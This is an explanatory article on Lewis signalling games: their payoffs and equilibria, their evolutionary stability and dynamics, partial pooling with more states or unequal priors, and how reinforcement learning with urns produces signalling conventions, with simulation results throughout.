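# Signalling games and their iterated variants: when and how agents come to communicate about what they perceive

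## What is a signalling game, and in what senses can it be iterated?

A signalling game is a model of communication between two players, one of whom knows something the other does not. The sender perceives some state of the world and sends a message. The receiver perceives only the message and then acts, and how well the act turns out depends on the state. In the versions that matter most for the study of language, the messages mean nothing at first, so any meaning they acquire has to come from how the players use them. Philosophers use the model to ask how words can have their meanings by convention, biologists to study alarm calls, economists to study hiring, and computer scientists to study the codes that neural networks develop when trained to communicate. The word "game" comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it does not imply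 that the players are competing. In the basic case they are not.

### The game step by step

Chance moves first. Game theorists treat it as a player, Nature, who draws a state at random. The rest of the round has four steps in the account that Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) give in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*. The sender observes the state; the sender chooses a message and sends it; the receiver, who sees the message and not the state, chooses an act; and both players receive a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. The usual notation, here as Freeborn (2025) has it in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, needs seven items:

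- S is the set of states, and P is the prior, the probability of each state before anyone sends anything.
- M is the set of messages, and A is the set of acts.
- σ is the sender's rule: for each state s, the probability σ(m | s) of sending each message m.
- ρ is the receiver's rule: for each message m, the probability ρ(a | m) of doing each act a.
- u is the payoff function: both players receive u(s, a) when the receiver does a in state s.

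Multiplying along the chain from state to message to act, and adding up over every combination, gives the payoff that a pair of rules earns on average:

U(σ, ρ) = Σ P(s) · σ(m | s) · ρ(a | m) · u(s, a)

The payoff u depends only on the state and the act, so a message matters to the players only through the act that follows it.

The smallest interesting case has two equally likely states, two messages and two acts. Suppose that the sender sees either a red circle (s₀) or a blue square (s₁), and that the receiver, in another room, must hand over a red circle (a₀) or a blue square (a₁). Both players get 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they do not. If each player follows a fixed rule, the sender has four rules to choose from and so does the receiver, which makes sixteen pairs. Their average payoffs are these:

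| Sender's rule | m₀→a₀, m₁→a₁ | m₀→a₁, m₁→a₀ | always a₀ | always a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀→m₀, s₁→m₁ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| s₀→m₁, s₁→m₀ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always m₀ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always m₁ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis calls the two pairs that earn 1 "signalling systems". In both, each state has its own message and the receiver always acts correctly. Nothing favours one over the other. Brian Skyrms (2008), in his 2010 book *Signals*, points out that if both players swap the two messages in their rules, every payoff stays the same, and he argues that this symmetry is what makes meaning conventional. (Some real signals may have a natural head start, but Skyrms sets such cases aside to study the hardest one.) In the bottom rows, the sender pools, sending the same message whatever the state. Pooling can also be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing their rule alone,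 but it is not always stable.

Players who waver fall in between. Let the sender send m₀ with probability p on seeing the red circle and with probability q on seeing the blue square, and let the receiver hand over the red circle with probability x after m₀ and y after m₁. The formula for U then reduces to

U = ½ + ½ (p − q)(x − y)

The first difference, p − q, measures how much the message depends on the state, and the second, x − y, measures how much the act depends on the message. If either is zero, the pair does no better than a coin toss, whatever the other player does. Neither player can start communication alone, which is why its origin needs explaining.

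### From agreement to convention, and from reason to learning

The model grew out of a dispute about language. David Lewis wrote in *Convention* (1969) that it is a platitude that convention rules language, since people could have used other words and elsewhere do. W. V. Quine and Morton White had challenged this platitude, arguing that the only conventions anyone properly understands are agreements, and that the first language cannot have begun with an agreement because the parties would have needed a language to make it. Bertrand Russell had raised the same difficulty in 1921, writing that one can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" voting to call a cow a cow (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007).

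Lewis replied with an analysis of convention that does without agreement. He started from coordination problems, an idea he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a coordination problem, people want to fit their actions together, and more than one way of doing so would work. One of his examples came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Both parties then wanted exactly one of them to call back. The residents fell into the habit of having the original caller do it, though the other party, or the older one, would have done as well. On Lewis's first definition, such a regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem. He later added that all of this must be common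 knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on).

Signalling is a coordination problem of this kind. In Lewis's example, the sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. He hangs no lantern for the first, one for the second and two for the third, so that Paul Revere knows whether to go home, warn of an approach by land or warn of an approach by sea. The two men agree on what Revere should do in each case. Any other assignment of lanterns to troop movements would have worked if both men had followed it. Lewis's account of convention is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a note that extends it to a single person coordinating with a later self.

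Lewis's players reason about one another and hold beliefs and intentions, so his model assumes minds that already have contents and explains only how signs come to share those contents. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, suggest that this is why the model had so little influence for years on philosophers who wanted a naturalistic theory of meaning. Skyrms changed that in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), where he dropped the assumptions of common knowledge and rational choice and showed that natural selection can produce the same signalling systems. Trial-and-error learning and imitation of successful agents can also produce them. In all these processes, as in rational choice, the sender's rule persists because of what the receiver does with the messages, and the receiver's rule persists because of how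 the sender produces them. Hu and colleagues add that agents who learn in these ways need not know that they are playing a communication game.

Skyrms also brought in information theory, the mathematics of transmission that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, found that "coordination" occurs 138 times in Lewis's book and "information" 11 times, while in Skyrms's *Signals* the figures are 7 and 358. They complain that this change makes it easy to forget that signals are for influencing what others do. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in his *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, sees two halves of one theory. Shannon assumed a sender and a receiver and asked what the channel between them must be like, while Lewis assumed a channel and asked why anyone would take up either role. The table above supports this view, since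 it contains a pair of rules under which the messages are perfectly informative but the payoff is zero, and describing what has gone wrong there requires both halves.

### Shared interests, cheap talk and costly signals

In Lewis's game the players want the same thing. The messages are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, bind nobody, and cannot be verified by the receiver. This becomes a problem only when interests diverge. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) allows for this by giving the sender and receiver separate payoff functions, both still defined on states and acts alone. Suppose that the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver hands over a red circle, whatever Nature drew. The sender will then send whichever message brings out the red circle, and a receiver who understands this will ignore the messages. Economists call it babbling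 when the sender's choice of message does not depend on the state. Interests can also partly align, and in the best-known model of such cases, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, closer preferences allow more informative messages.

In costly signalling, unlike cheap talk, the message itself affects the payoffs. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) gives the standard form, in which each player's payoff depends on the sender's type (the state, here a fact about the sender), the signal and the act. The classic case is Michael Spence's 1973 job market model, which *Issues in Communication Game* contrasts with cheap talk. Workers know their own ability, but an employer sees only their education when setting a salary. Every worker wants a high salary, so the employer would learn nothing from a worker's claim to be able. But if schooling costs able workers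 less than others, there can be a level of education that only able workers find worth acquiring. The employer can then infer ability from education, even if the schooling taught the worker nothing. Differences in cost make the signal informative here, as common interest does in Lewis's games. Many economists mean this kind of game when they say "signalling game", which can confuse readers who come from philosophy.

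### Three things that people call iteration

Writers on signalling use "iterated" and "rounds" to mean different things. One task can illustrate the differences, in which a sender sees a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square and must tell a receiver which it sees.

In repeated play, the same two players play the game many times, with a fresh shape each time, and adjust their rules to the results. Freeborn means this when he writes that players learn meanings through successive iterations. So do Hu and colleagues, who define the repeated game as an endless sequence of states, messages and acts, with an updating rule for each player, and say that a single play holds little interest for them. In *Memory Is Communication*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents running on the language model Gemma 4 31B name a target among four shapes that varied in colour,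 form and size. The sender could use only strings of one, two or three of the letters A, B and C, which had no assigned meaning, and after each guess both agents learned the target and the outcome. Each pair played forty rounds, and the researchers recorded the shortest string length with which a pair got at least 85% right over the last ten, where guessing would give 25%. This length averaged 2.67 letters when every target was a fresh random draw, and 1 when the previous target came back with probability 0.95. A fixed cycle of targets, which the agents could in principle have worked out, did not shorten the strings. The result is preliminary, because there were three runs per setting and far fewer distinct shapes to name in the repetitive condition, but it does show how repeated play can make a message depend on what the players already share.

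Each of those forty rounds was still one-shot, with one message about the shape followed by one act. Most work with neural networks is also one-shot: the agents may train on thousands of inputs without ever exchanging a second message about any of them. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a "vanilla" set-up, in which the sender observes an input and sends one message, and the receiver picks the matching item from a set of candidates. This choice among candidates makes it a referential game. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, describe Lewis's own game in those terms, though Lewis's receiver chooses an act and need not see any candidates.

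In a multi-round game, the players can exchange several messages about the same stimulus before the receiver acts. The receiver might ask about colour, hear "red", ask about form, hear "circle", and then choose a shape. The naming scheme for referential games in *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) separates the number of rounds from the length of a message, so a sender who writes fourteen symbols in a row has still sent one message. The scheme counts the basic game as having zero rounds, because the receiver cannot reply and so cannot clear up an ambiguity. Skyrms describes a small game in which the receiver's message matters. Nature sets the receiver one of two problems, such as matching the colour or the form of the hidden shape. The receiver sends one of two messages, and the sender then chooses which feature to inspect and answers with one of two messages. With a suitable code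 for both the question and the answer, the receiver always acts correctly.

The remaining sense is iterated learning, in which a code passes to new learners. One player names the four shapes, a newcomer studies some of those names and then names the shapes for the next newcomer, and so on. Zubek and colleagues call this vertical transmission, in contrast to the horizontal interaction between a sender and a receiver, and stress how much it differs from Lewis's game. In its pure form, nobody acts on a message or earns a payoff, so the learners' problem is memory rather than coordination. Smith, Kirby and Brighton simulated it in 2003 with simple neural networks, each trained on only part of its predecessor's output. Codes emerged in which specific parts of a message stood for specific properties of an object. Kirby, Cornish and Smith obtained similar results with people in 2008. *The rise and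 evolution of a referential code* (2026), a study of simulated bees, also lists this kind of transmission as a route to a code separate from Lewis's recurring coordination problem.

An experiment can combine all three kinds of iteration. Some researchers have neural networks play a signalling game over many stimuli and periodically erase one player's memory, so that its partner has to teach it the code again. The distinction still matters when explaining a result, because repeated play provides feedback about success, several rounds let the receiver influence what it hears about the current shape, and new learners eliminate whatever is hard to learn from a few examples.

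### Grounded messages and two ways to measure a code

The states s₀ and s₁ are only labels. A code is grounded when its messages connect to something the players perceive, such as an image, a colour or a sound. Both players must then also work out which features are worth mentioning, because a picture of a red circle does not come with a list of them. In a 2005 simulation by Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme, the players saw sets of four colours as points in a continuous space, and had to settle which colours belonged together while also settling what to call them. With images or sounds, it is unclear what a successful message is about, so researchers need measures that do not assume the answer, two of which recur throughout the field.

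Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) · log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

Take the four shapes, equally likely, and a sender who names only the colour. "Red" raises the probability of the red circle from ¼ to ½, and the same holds for every shape and its message:

log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = 1 for each of the four pairs that occur, and each pair has probability ¼  
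I = 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1 bit, out of the 2 bits that it takes to single out one shape in four

The missing bit is the object's form. *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (2019), which studies this kind of partial code, found that when all objects were equally common, the agents communicated about an arbitrary subset of the objects' features. Skyrms notes that a high value on this measure does not prove that the players succeed. If a receiver always hands over the wrong one of two shapes, the sender's messages still carry their full bit.

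Topographic similarity is the correlation, over pairs of stimuli, between how much the stimuli differ and how much their messages differ. Researchers use it as a sign of compositional structure, in which the parts of a message stand for parts of what it describes. Suppose that the sender writes two letters, the first for colour (A red, B blue) and the second for form (A circle, B square), so that a red square is AB. The four shapes make six pairs. Counting the features in which two shapes differ, and the positions in which their messages differ, gives:

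Shapes 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1; messages 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1; correlation 1  
After the two squares swap messages: shapes 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1; messages 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2; correlation −0.5

Both codes are signalling systems that carry 2 bits. A receiver who has memorised either one does equally well, but only the orderly code would help a newcomer guess the name of a shape they had never heard described. In practice, researchers compute the figure over large samples. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) computed it from 5,000 pairs of inputs and messages, using a standard measure of vector similarity instead of counting differing features. The result depends on the measure chosen, and for photographs or recordings, which have no agreed list of features, the experimenter must first decide what makes two stimuli alike.

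## Which ways of signalling are equilibria, and which are stable?

A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing their rule alone, and a strict equilibrium if every such change would lower the payoff. The smallest game has two equally likely states and two messages; the equilibria can differ when there are more or fewer messages than states. The average payoff is U = ½ + ½ (p − q)(x − y), where p and q describe the sender's rule and x and y the receiver's. If x is larger than y, the sender does best by maximising p − q, which means always sending m₀ for a red circle and m₁ for a blue square. The receiver's best reply is then to hand over the matching shape every time, and the two have a signalling system. If x is smaller than y, the same reasoning gives the other signalling system.

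The remaining case is x = y, in which the receiver ignores the message. The sender then has no reason to change, since no message makes any difference. The receiver has no reason to change only if p = q, so that the messages carry no information. All the other equilibria are therefore pooling equilibria, and in all of them the players succeed half the time. Suppose that the sender always sends m₀ and the receiver always hands over a red circle. If the sender starts sending m₁ for blue squares, the receiver still hands over a red circle. If instead the receiver plans to answer m₁ with a blue square, nothing changes, because the sender never sends m₁. Neither change affects how often they succeed, whereas a player who departs alone from a signalling system does worse. Huttegger (2007) shows in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that signalling systems are the only strict equilibria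 however many states there are. With three states there are six of them.

Knowing a game's equilibria is not enough to predict which one the players will reach. Lewis thought one equilibrium might stand out. In his example, someone who finds quicksand warns others by planting a scarecrow in it, sunk up to the chest. Huttegger objects that a passer-by who understands this must already take the scarecrow to represent a person, so the signal has some meaning before any convention begins. He follows Skyrms in asking instead what happens in a population whose members do not reason about the game.

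### Invasion and selection

Imagine a large population in which each individual has a code, made up of a rule for sending and a rule for receiving, and takes each role half the time with partners met at random. Write F(c, d) for the average payoff of someone with code c who meets someone with code d. John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed in 1973 that c is evolutionarily stable if, for every other code d, one of these holds:

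F(d, c) < F(c, c)  
F(d, c) = F(c, c) and F(d, d) < F(c, d)

A code c is evolutionarily stable if rare newcomers with any other code d either do worse against the residents than the residents do among themselves, or tie with them but do worse among themselves than the residents do against the newcomers. Neutral stability also allows a tie in the second comparison, so newcomers may linger but cannot take over. In a signalling game both players get the same payoff, so F(c, d), the payoff to code c against code d, equals F(d, c). Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, uses this to simplify the test for neutral stability: newcomers who tie with the residents must not do better among themselves than the residents do.

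Pooling is not evolutionarily stable when the two states are equally likely. Residents who always send m₀ and always hand over a red circle earn ½. Newcomers with a signalling system also earn ½ from the residents, but they earn 1 from each other, so their numbers grow. Karl Wärneryd showed in 1993 that signalling systems are the only evolutionarily stable codes. They are also the only neutrally stable codes if everyone in the population has the same code and never randomises. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty".

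These tests ask only whether a few newcomers can unsettle a population that has already settled. To find out where a mixed population will go, theorists mostly use the replicator dynamics, in which a rule spreads at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average:

dzᵢ/dt = zᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here zᵢ is the share of the population with rule i, fᵢ is the average payoff of that rule and f̄ is the average payoff over the whole population. A rule may spread because its users have more offspring or because others imitate them.

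Take separate populations of senders and receivers, and leave out the pooling rules for a moment. Let X be the share of senders who use m₀ for the red circle and m₁ for the blue square, and let Y be the share of receivers who interpret the messages in that way. All the others do the reverse. The first group of senders earns Y and the second earns 1 − Y, which gives

dX/dt = X(1 − X)(2Y − 1)  
dY/dt = Y(1 − Y)(2X − 1)

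A way of sending therefore spreads when more than half of the receivers understand it, and a way of receiving spreads when more than half of the senders use it. If the share of senders using the first code (X) and the share of receivers using it (Y) add up to more than 1, everyone ends up with that code. If they add up to less than 1, everyone ends up with the second. If they add up to exactly 1, both populations settle at an even split between the codes, but any change in that sum, however small, leads everyone to one code or the other.

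Huttegger proved that this result still holds when individuals can have any of the sixteen possible codes, including those that pool. With two equally likely states, the starting points that do not lead to a signalling system have measure zero, so a random starting point leads to one with probability one. The average payoff rises along every path, which rules out endless cycles, and every pooling state is unstable.

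### Three states

With three equally likely states the guarantee disappears. Suppose that the sender sends m₁ in both state 1 and state 2. In state 3 the sender uses two synonyms, m₂ with probability α and m₃ with probability 1 − α. The receiver answers m₂ and m₃ with act 3, and answers m₁ with act 1 with probability β and with act 2 otherwise. The average success is

U = ⅓ · β + ⅓ · (1 − β) + ⅓ · 1 = ⅔

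In this equilibrium, the sender uses m₁ in states 1 and 2 and either m₂ or m₃ in state 3, and the receiver answers m₁ with act 1 or act 2 and the other messages with act 3. They earn ⅔ on average, compared with ⅓ for complete pooling and 1 for a signalling system. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In states 1 and 2, m₁ sometimes leads to the right act, while m₂ and m₃ always lead to act 3, which is right only in state 3. The receiver has no better reply because m₁ leaves states 1 and 2 equally likely, and the other two messages come only from state 3. To do better, both would have to change at once, for example with the sender using m₃ only in state 2 and the receiver answering it with act 2.

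A few newcomers who have made both changes together could in principle spread. Whether they do depends on how mixed the residents are, as Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, worked out. Let the newcomers use m₁, m₂ and m₃ for states 1, 2 and 3, and read them accordingly. In a population, α and β are the shares of residents who follow each variant of the rules. Against residents the newcomers earn:

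as senders: ⅓ (β + 0 + 1) = (1 + β)/3  
as receivers: ⅓ (1 + 0 + 1 − α) = (2 − α)/3

If no resident uses m₂ (α = 0) and every resident answers m₁ with act 1 (β = 1), the newcomers earn ⅔ in either role. They do as well against residents as residents do, and they communicate perfectly with each other, so they take over. But if α and β are both ½, the newcomers earn only ½ in either role and die out before they are common enough to meet each other often. Because the residents use both synonyms, neither can be put to better use.

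Populations can therefore settle into partial pooling. In simulations with random starting shares, about 4.7% of starting points led there and the rest led to signalling systems. Huttegger and Pawlowitsch separately proved that this happens with any number of states above two and is not an artefact of slow simulations. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of *Signals*, Skyrms reports that complete pooling never appeared in the three-state runs, and he withdraws his claim of moral certainty.

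In *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (2008), Pawlowitsch went on to identify exactly which equilibria are neutrally stable. In these equilibria, two states may share a message only if neither uses any other message, and two messages may stand for the same state only if neither stands for any other state. There also cannot be both an unused message and a state that receivers never infer. Suppose the sender uses m₁ 30% of the time and m₂ 70% of the time in both state 1 and state 2, the receiver responds to either message with act 1 in 60% of cases and act 2 in the rest, and state 3 has its own message. This code also succeeds ⅔ of the time, but it is unstable because newcomers with a signalling system earn ⅔ against it and 1 among themselves. Pawlowitsch's result explains why, in simulations that Martin Nowak and David Krakauer published in 1999, populations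 settled on codes with some messages unused and others standing for more than one state. Selection leaves such codes in place because they are neutrally stable, though Nowak and Krakauer were mistaken in supposing that they could be evolutionarily stable.

The loss can be much greater than a third. *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) describes a family of such codes in which all messages but one stand for the same state, and the last message covers all the other states. The average success is then 2/n for n states, or 20% for ten. The 4.7% figure is for three states and should not be applied to larger games.

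### When one state is much likelier than the other

Even in the two-state game, agents are no longer guaranteed to end up communicating if one state is more likely than the other. If the red circle comes up 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores every message and always hands over a red circle is right equally often, so communication can add at most 10 percentage points.

Suppose that all receivers do this, while half of the senders always send m₀ and the other half always send m₁. A few senders who start to distinguish the shapes do neither better nor worse, because nobody is listening. A few receivers who start to listen do much worse. The residents' messages are unrelated to the shape, so a listener hands over a red circle half the time and a blue square half the time:

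½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.5

With equal odds, the residents also earned only 0.5, so listeners were at no disadvantage and could persist until informative senders multiplied. Here, listeners earn 0.4 less than the residents per encounter.

Listening may not be worthwhile even when informative senders are common. In a simplified game in which every sender uses one of two signalling codes, a receiver who listens for the first code succeeds as often as senders use it. A receiver who ignores the signal and always hands over a red circle succeeds 90% of the time. Listening is therefore better only when more than 90% of senders share a code. Hofbauer and Huttegger find a line of equilibria in which receivers ignore the signal and between 10% and 90% of senders use the first code.

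Huttegger proved that, whenever the states are not equally likely, a set of starting points with positive measure leads to outcomes of this sort and the rest lead to signalling systems. His simulations suggest that, when one state is nearly certain, the set of starting points that miss a signalling system is almost as large as the sets that reach one. Skyrms points out that this failure becomes more likely as the odds become more unequal, but it also matters less, because the agents have less to gain from signalling.

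The argument for ignoring alarm calls assumes that every success is worth the same. If a predator turns up on one day in ten, and responding correctly to it is worth nine times as much as responding correctly to an ordinary day, the two states carry equal weight (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1) and the argument fails. Skyrms uses predators to make this point, and Hofbauer and Huttegger include it in their model by letting a state's weight reflect its importance as well as its frequency.

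### Mutation, chance and the company one keeps

All these suboptimal outcomes have a weakness. They form continuous lines or squares of equilibria along which selection does not operate, so a small addition to the model can change where populations end up. The most natural addition is mutation, which can also represent experiments and mistakes. Hofbauer and Huttegger give senders a mutation rate ε and receivers a rate δ, and let every rule mutate into every other with equal probability. With equal odds, the pooling equilibria collapse to a single unstable point, and populations reach a signalling system from almost any start. With unequal odds, the outcome depends on how the two rates compare. If w is the probability of the likelier state, a state in which nearly all receivers ignore the messages stays stable as long as

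δ/ε < 2(2w − 1)² / (1 − 2w + 2w²)

For w = 0.7 the right-hand side is about 0.55, so equal mutation rates are enough to rescue signalling. It reaches 1 at about w = 0.79. At w = 0.9 it is about 1.56, so receivers have to experiment more than one and a half times as often as senders, and it approaches 2 as the likelier state becomes certain. Receivers' experiments matter because they produce receivers who respond to signals, and without these, informative senders gain nothing. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, a later survey by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, states that equal rates always suffice, but this holds only for a truncated version of the game that omits some of the rules.

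Mutation also destabilises partial pooling with three states, though very slowly. At a mutation rate of 1%, Huttegger and colleagues found that small departures from the partial pooling point grow at a rate of about 0.003 per unit of time, compared with 0.485 for departures from complete babbling in the two-state game. Given enough time, every simulated infinite population reached a signalling system, or a state close to one in which mutation keeps some individuals using other strategies.

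How much this helps a finite population depends on its size. Huttegger and colleagues simulated separate groups of senders and receivers in the three-state game. At each step, one rule from each group reproduced, with a probability that depended on its success, and replaced the rule of a randomly chosen individual. The table gives the share of runs that ended at or near a signalling system.

| Individuals in each group | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
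|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

Without mutation, small groups often lose the rules they need before those rules can spread. Mutation brings the rules back, but more mutation makes signalling less reliable. Runs that reached signalling averaged about 98% success with 1% mutation and about 90% with 5%. In the largest groups, 1% mutation made hardly any difference, though it may work too slowly there to show an effect in these runs, which stopped after a hundred replacements per individual.

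Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, proved a stronger result for finite populations in which individuals usually copy the most successful member and occasionally mutate. As mutations become rarer, the population spends almost all of its time with everyone sharing one maximally efficient code, though the code changes now and then. The result differs from that of the infinite model because copying soon leaves everyone with identical rules, removing the mixture of synonyms that protects partial pooling. Huttegger had already noted that random drift could also remove this protection, by carrying a mixed population to a point where newcomers with a signalling system can spread. The theorem assumes equally likely states and concerns the very long run, so it does not establish how long a population may remain stuck first.

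Another remedy is for individuals to meet their own kind more often than chance would allow. Skyrms takes a two-state game with odds of 80 to 20 and lets each individual meet its own type with an extra probability e, as relatives or neighbours might. Residents who ignore messages earn 0.8. A rare newcomer with a signalling system earns 0.8 from them as a sender and 0.5 as a receiver, or 0.65 on average, and earns 1 from its own kind. It spreads if

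e · 1 + (1 − e) · 0.65 > 0.8

which requires e to be above about 0.43. Skyrms places the switch between 0.4 and 0.5. The same calculation for odds of 90 to 10 gives about 0.67. Some degree of assortment will always work as long as neither state is certain, but with lopsided odds it has to be very strong.

Such assortment can arise when agents interact with their neighbours. Huttegger cites simulations by Patrick Grim and colleagues and by Kevin Zollman in which signalling systems were likely to emerge when individuals played in this way. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), local conventions about how to respond to signals formed and withstood invasion on a grid of 40 by 40 agents. These agents faced dilemmas of cooperation, so unlike in Lewis's game, their interests were not fully shared.

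People in a laboratory have similar difficulties, though they learn within an hour or so instead of evolving. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had groups of six senders and six receivers play for money, with new random pairs in each round. In the two-state games, the sender saw one of two symbols and chose one of two signals, the receiver guessed the symbol, and then both learned the outcome. Each treatment lasted sixty rounds, with the symbols' odds set at 50 to 50, 70 to 30 or 90 to 10. Another version had three equally likely symbols. The groups quickly developed conventions when there were two equally likely symbols. They were less likely to develop signals with clear meanings when one symbol was more common or when there were three.

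## How does repeated play turn meaningless messages into informative ones?

The people in those laboratory groups changed their own behaviour, whereas selection changes a population by letting some rules spread at the expense of others. A learner has only its own past rounds to learn from. In 1995 the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published the simplest learning rule that theorists use for signalling games. The learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to the total reward that option has earned so far, so it needs to remember only rewards. Psychologists know a version of the rule as Herrnstein's matching law, and Freeborn still builds on it in 2025.

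### The urn model

The rule is easiest to picture with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each message. Each of the sender's urns starts with one ball for each message, and each of the receiver's starts with one ball for each act. On seeing a red circle, the sender draws a ball at random from the red-circle urn and sends the message named on it. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that message and performs the act named on the ball. If the act matches the state, each player puts the ball back along with another of the same kind. Otherwise, they only put the balls back.

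The two players always add balls on the same occasions, so a single table of counts describes both of them. Write V(s, m) for the number of balls that link state s with message m. The sender's and receiver's probabilities are then

σ(m | s) = V(s, m) ÷ (total of row s)  
ρ(s | m) = V(s, m) ÷ (total of column m)

where ρ(s | m) is the probability that the receiver does the act that suits s. In the first round every draw is a coin toss, so the players succeed half the time. Suppose that Nature draws a red circle, the sender draws m₀, and the receiver hands over a red circle. The table is now:

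| | m₀ | m₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 |

In the next round the chance of success is

red circle: ⅔ · ⅔ + ⅓ · ½ = 11/18  
blue square: ½ · ⅓ + ½ · ½ = 5/12  
average: ½ (11/18 + 5/12) = 37/72 ≈ 0.514

The earlier formula for the average payoff gives the same figure, since ½ + ½ (⅔ − ½)(⅔ − ½) = 37/72. The gain is small because it depends on the product of two slight leanings, one in each player. Success with red circles has risen to 61%, but success with blue squares has fallen to 42%, because the receiver now leans towards red after getting m₀ and the sender still sends m₀ for half of the blue squares.

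A second success can raise or lower the chance of success in the next round. The chance rises to 5/9 if the players succeed with the blue square and m₁, and to 17/32 if they repeat their first success. It falls back to exactly ½ if they succeed by linking the red circle with m₁ or the blue square with m₀. The successes that raise the chance have a combined probability of 25/72, and those that lower it 12/72. Averaged over all outcomes of the second round, including failure, the chance of success rises from 0.514 to 0.521. Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff rises on average for any number of states and messages, and that it therefore converges to some value.

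With two equally likely states, that value is 1. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability one, and that each of the two signalling systems emerges with probability ½. Their proof follows the proportions of balls in the table, and one quantity does most of the work:

D = x(red, m₀) · x(blue, m₁) − x(red, m₁) · x(blue, m₀)

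Here x is a cell's share of all the balls. When D is zero, the two rows have the same proportions, so the messages carry no information. After the first success above, D is (2 · 1 − 1 · 1)/25 = 0.04. Argiento and colleagues first show that the expected movement of the proportions is zero only where D is zero or at one of the signalling systems. Everywhere else, they show, the expected movement pushes D further from zero without changing its sign. Each new ball matters less as the urns fill up, so in the long run the proportions follow this expected movement closely. Random draws keep the players from settling at D = 0. If the urns start with unequal numbers of balls, the players still end up with a signalling system, but the two systems are no longer equally likely.

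The theorem describes behaviour in the limit, and convergence can be slow. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated the two-state game a thousand times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 99.9%, but three runs were still under 80% and needed more rounds.

### Where urn learning gets stuck

Barrett's runs with more than two states often ended in partial pooling. After a million rounds, 9.6% of runs had not reached a signalling system with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) and *How signaling conventions are established* (2021) both use these rates, rounded, as their baseline for simple reinforcement. The rates come from simulation, but Hu and colleagues have proved that a partial pooling outcome has positive probability as long as no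 link between a state and a message belongs to both a synonym and a bottleneck.

The failed three-state runs had the same structure that protects partial pooling from newcomers in an evolving population. In one of them, the sender used two synonyms for state A, one 186,293 times and the other 146,829 times, and used the remaining message for both B and C. The receiver answered that shared message with act B about 62% of the time and act C otherwise, and the pair succeeded two-thirds of the time. Beyond a point, more practice does not seem to help. In the four-state game, the failure rate fell from 95% after a thousand rounds to 32% after ten thousand and 23% after a hundred thousand, and then hardly moved. Nineteen of a hundred runs still failed after a hundred million rounds.

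Many eight-state runs fail to reach a perfect code, but most of those still communicate fairly well. A code that confuses a single pair of states succeeds seven times out of eight, and 54.8% of all eight-state runs ended with a success rate between 75% and 87.5%. None of the thousand runs ended below 50%, although a population under selection can in principle get stuck at 2/8, or 25%.

Signalling systems emerge less often when the states are not equally likely, as is also true under selection. With three equally likely states, 92 of 100 runs reached a signalling system. That number fell to 69 when the states had probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, to 42 with 25%, 25% and 50%, and to 12 with 20%, 20% and 60%. When one state came up 80% of the time, none of the 100 runs reached one.

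### Forgetting, punishment and switching

Agents never remove balls from their urns, so early chance outcomes keep affecting their choices. Todd and colleagues explain that each new round has less effect as rewards accumulate, and agents with a poor code become very unlikely to find a better one. Several changes to the learning rule address this problem, and Barrett tried most of them.

The first is to punish failure by removing a ball of the kind just drawn, always leaving at least one. The table shows results from a thousand runs of a million rounds each. For four states, it gives the share of runs with a success rate above 80%, and for eight states, the share in the top band of success rates, roughly seven-eighths and above.

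| Balls added after success / removed after failure | Four states | Eight states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 / 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 / 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 / 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |
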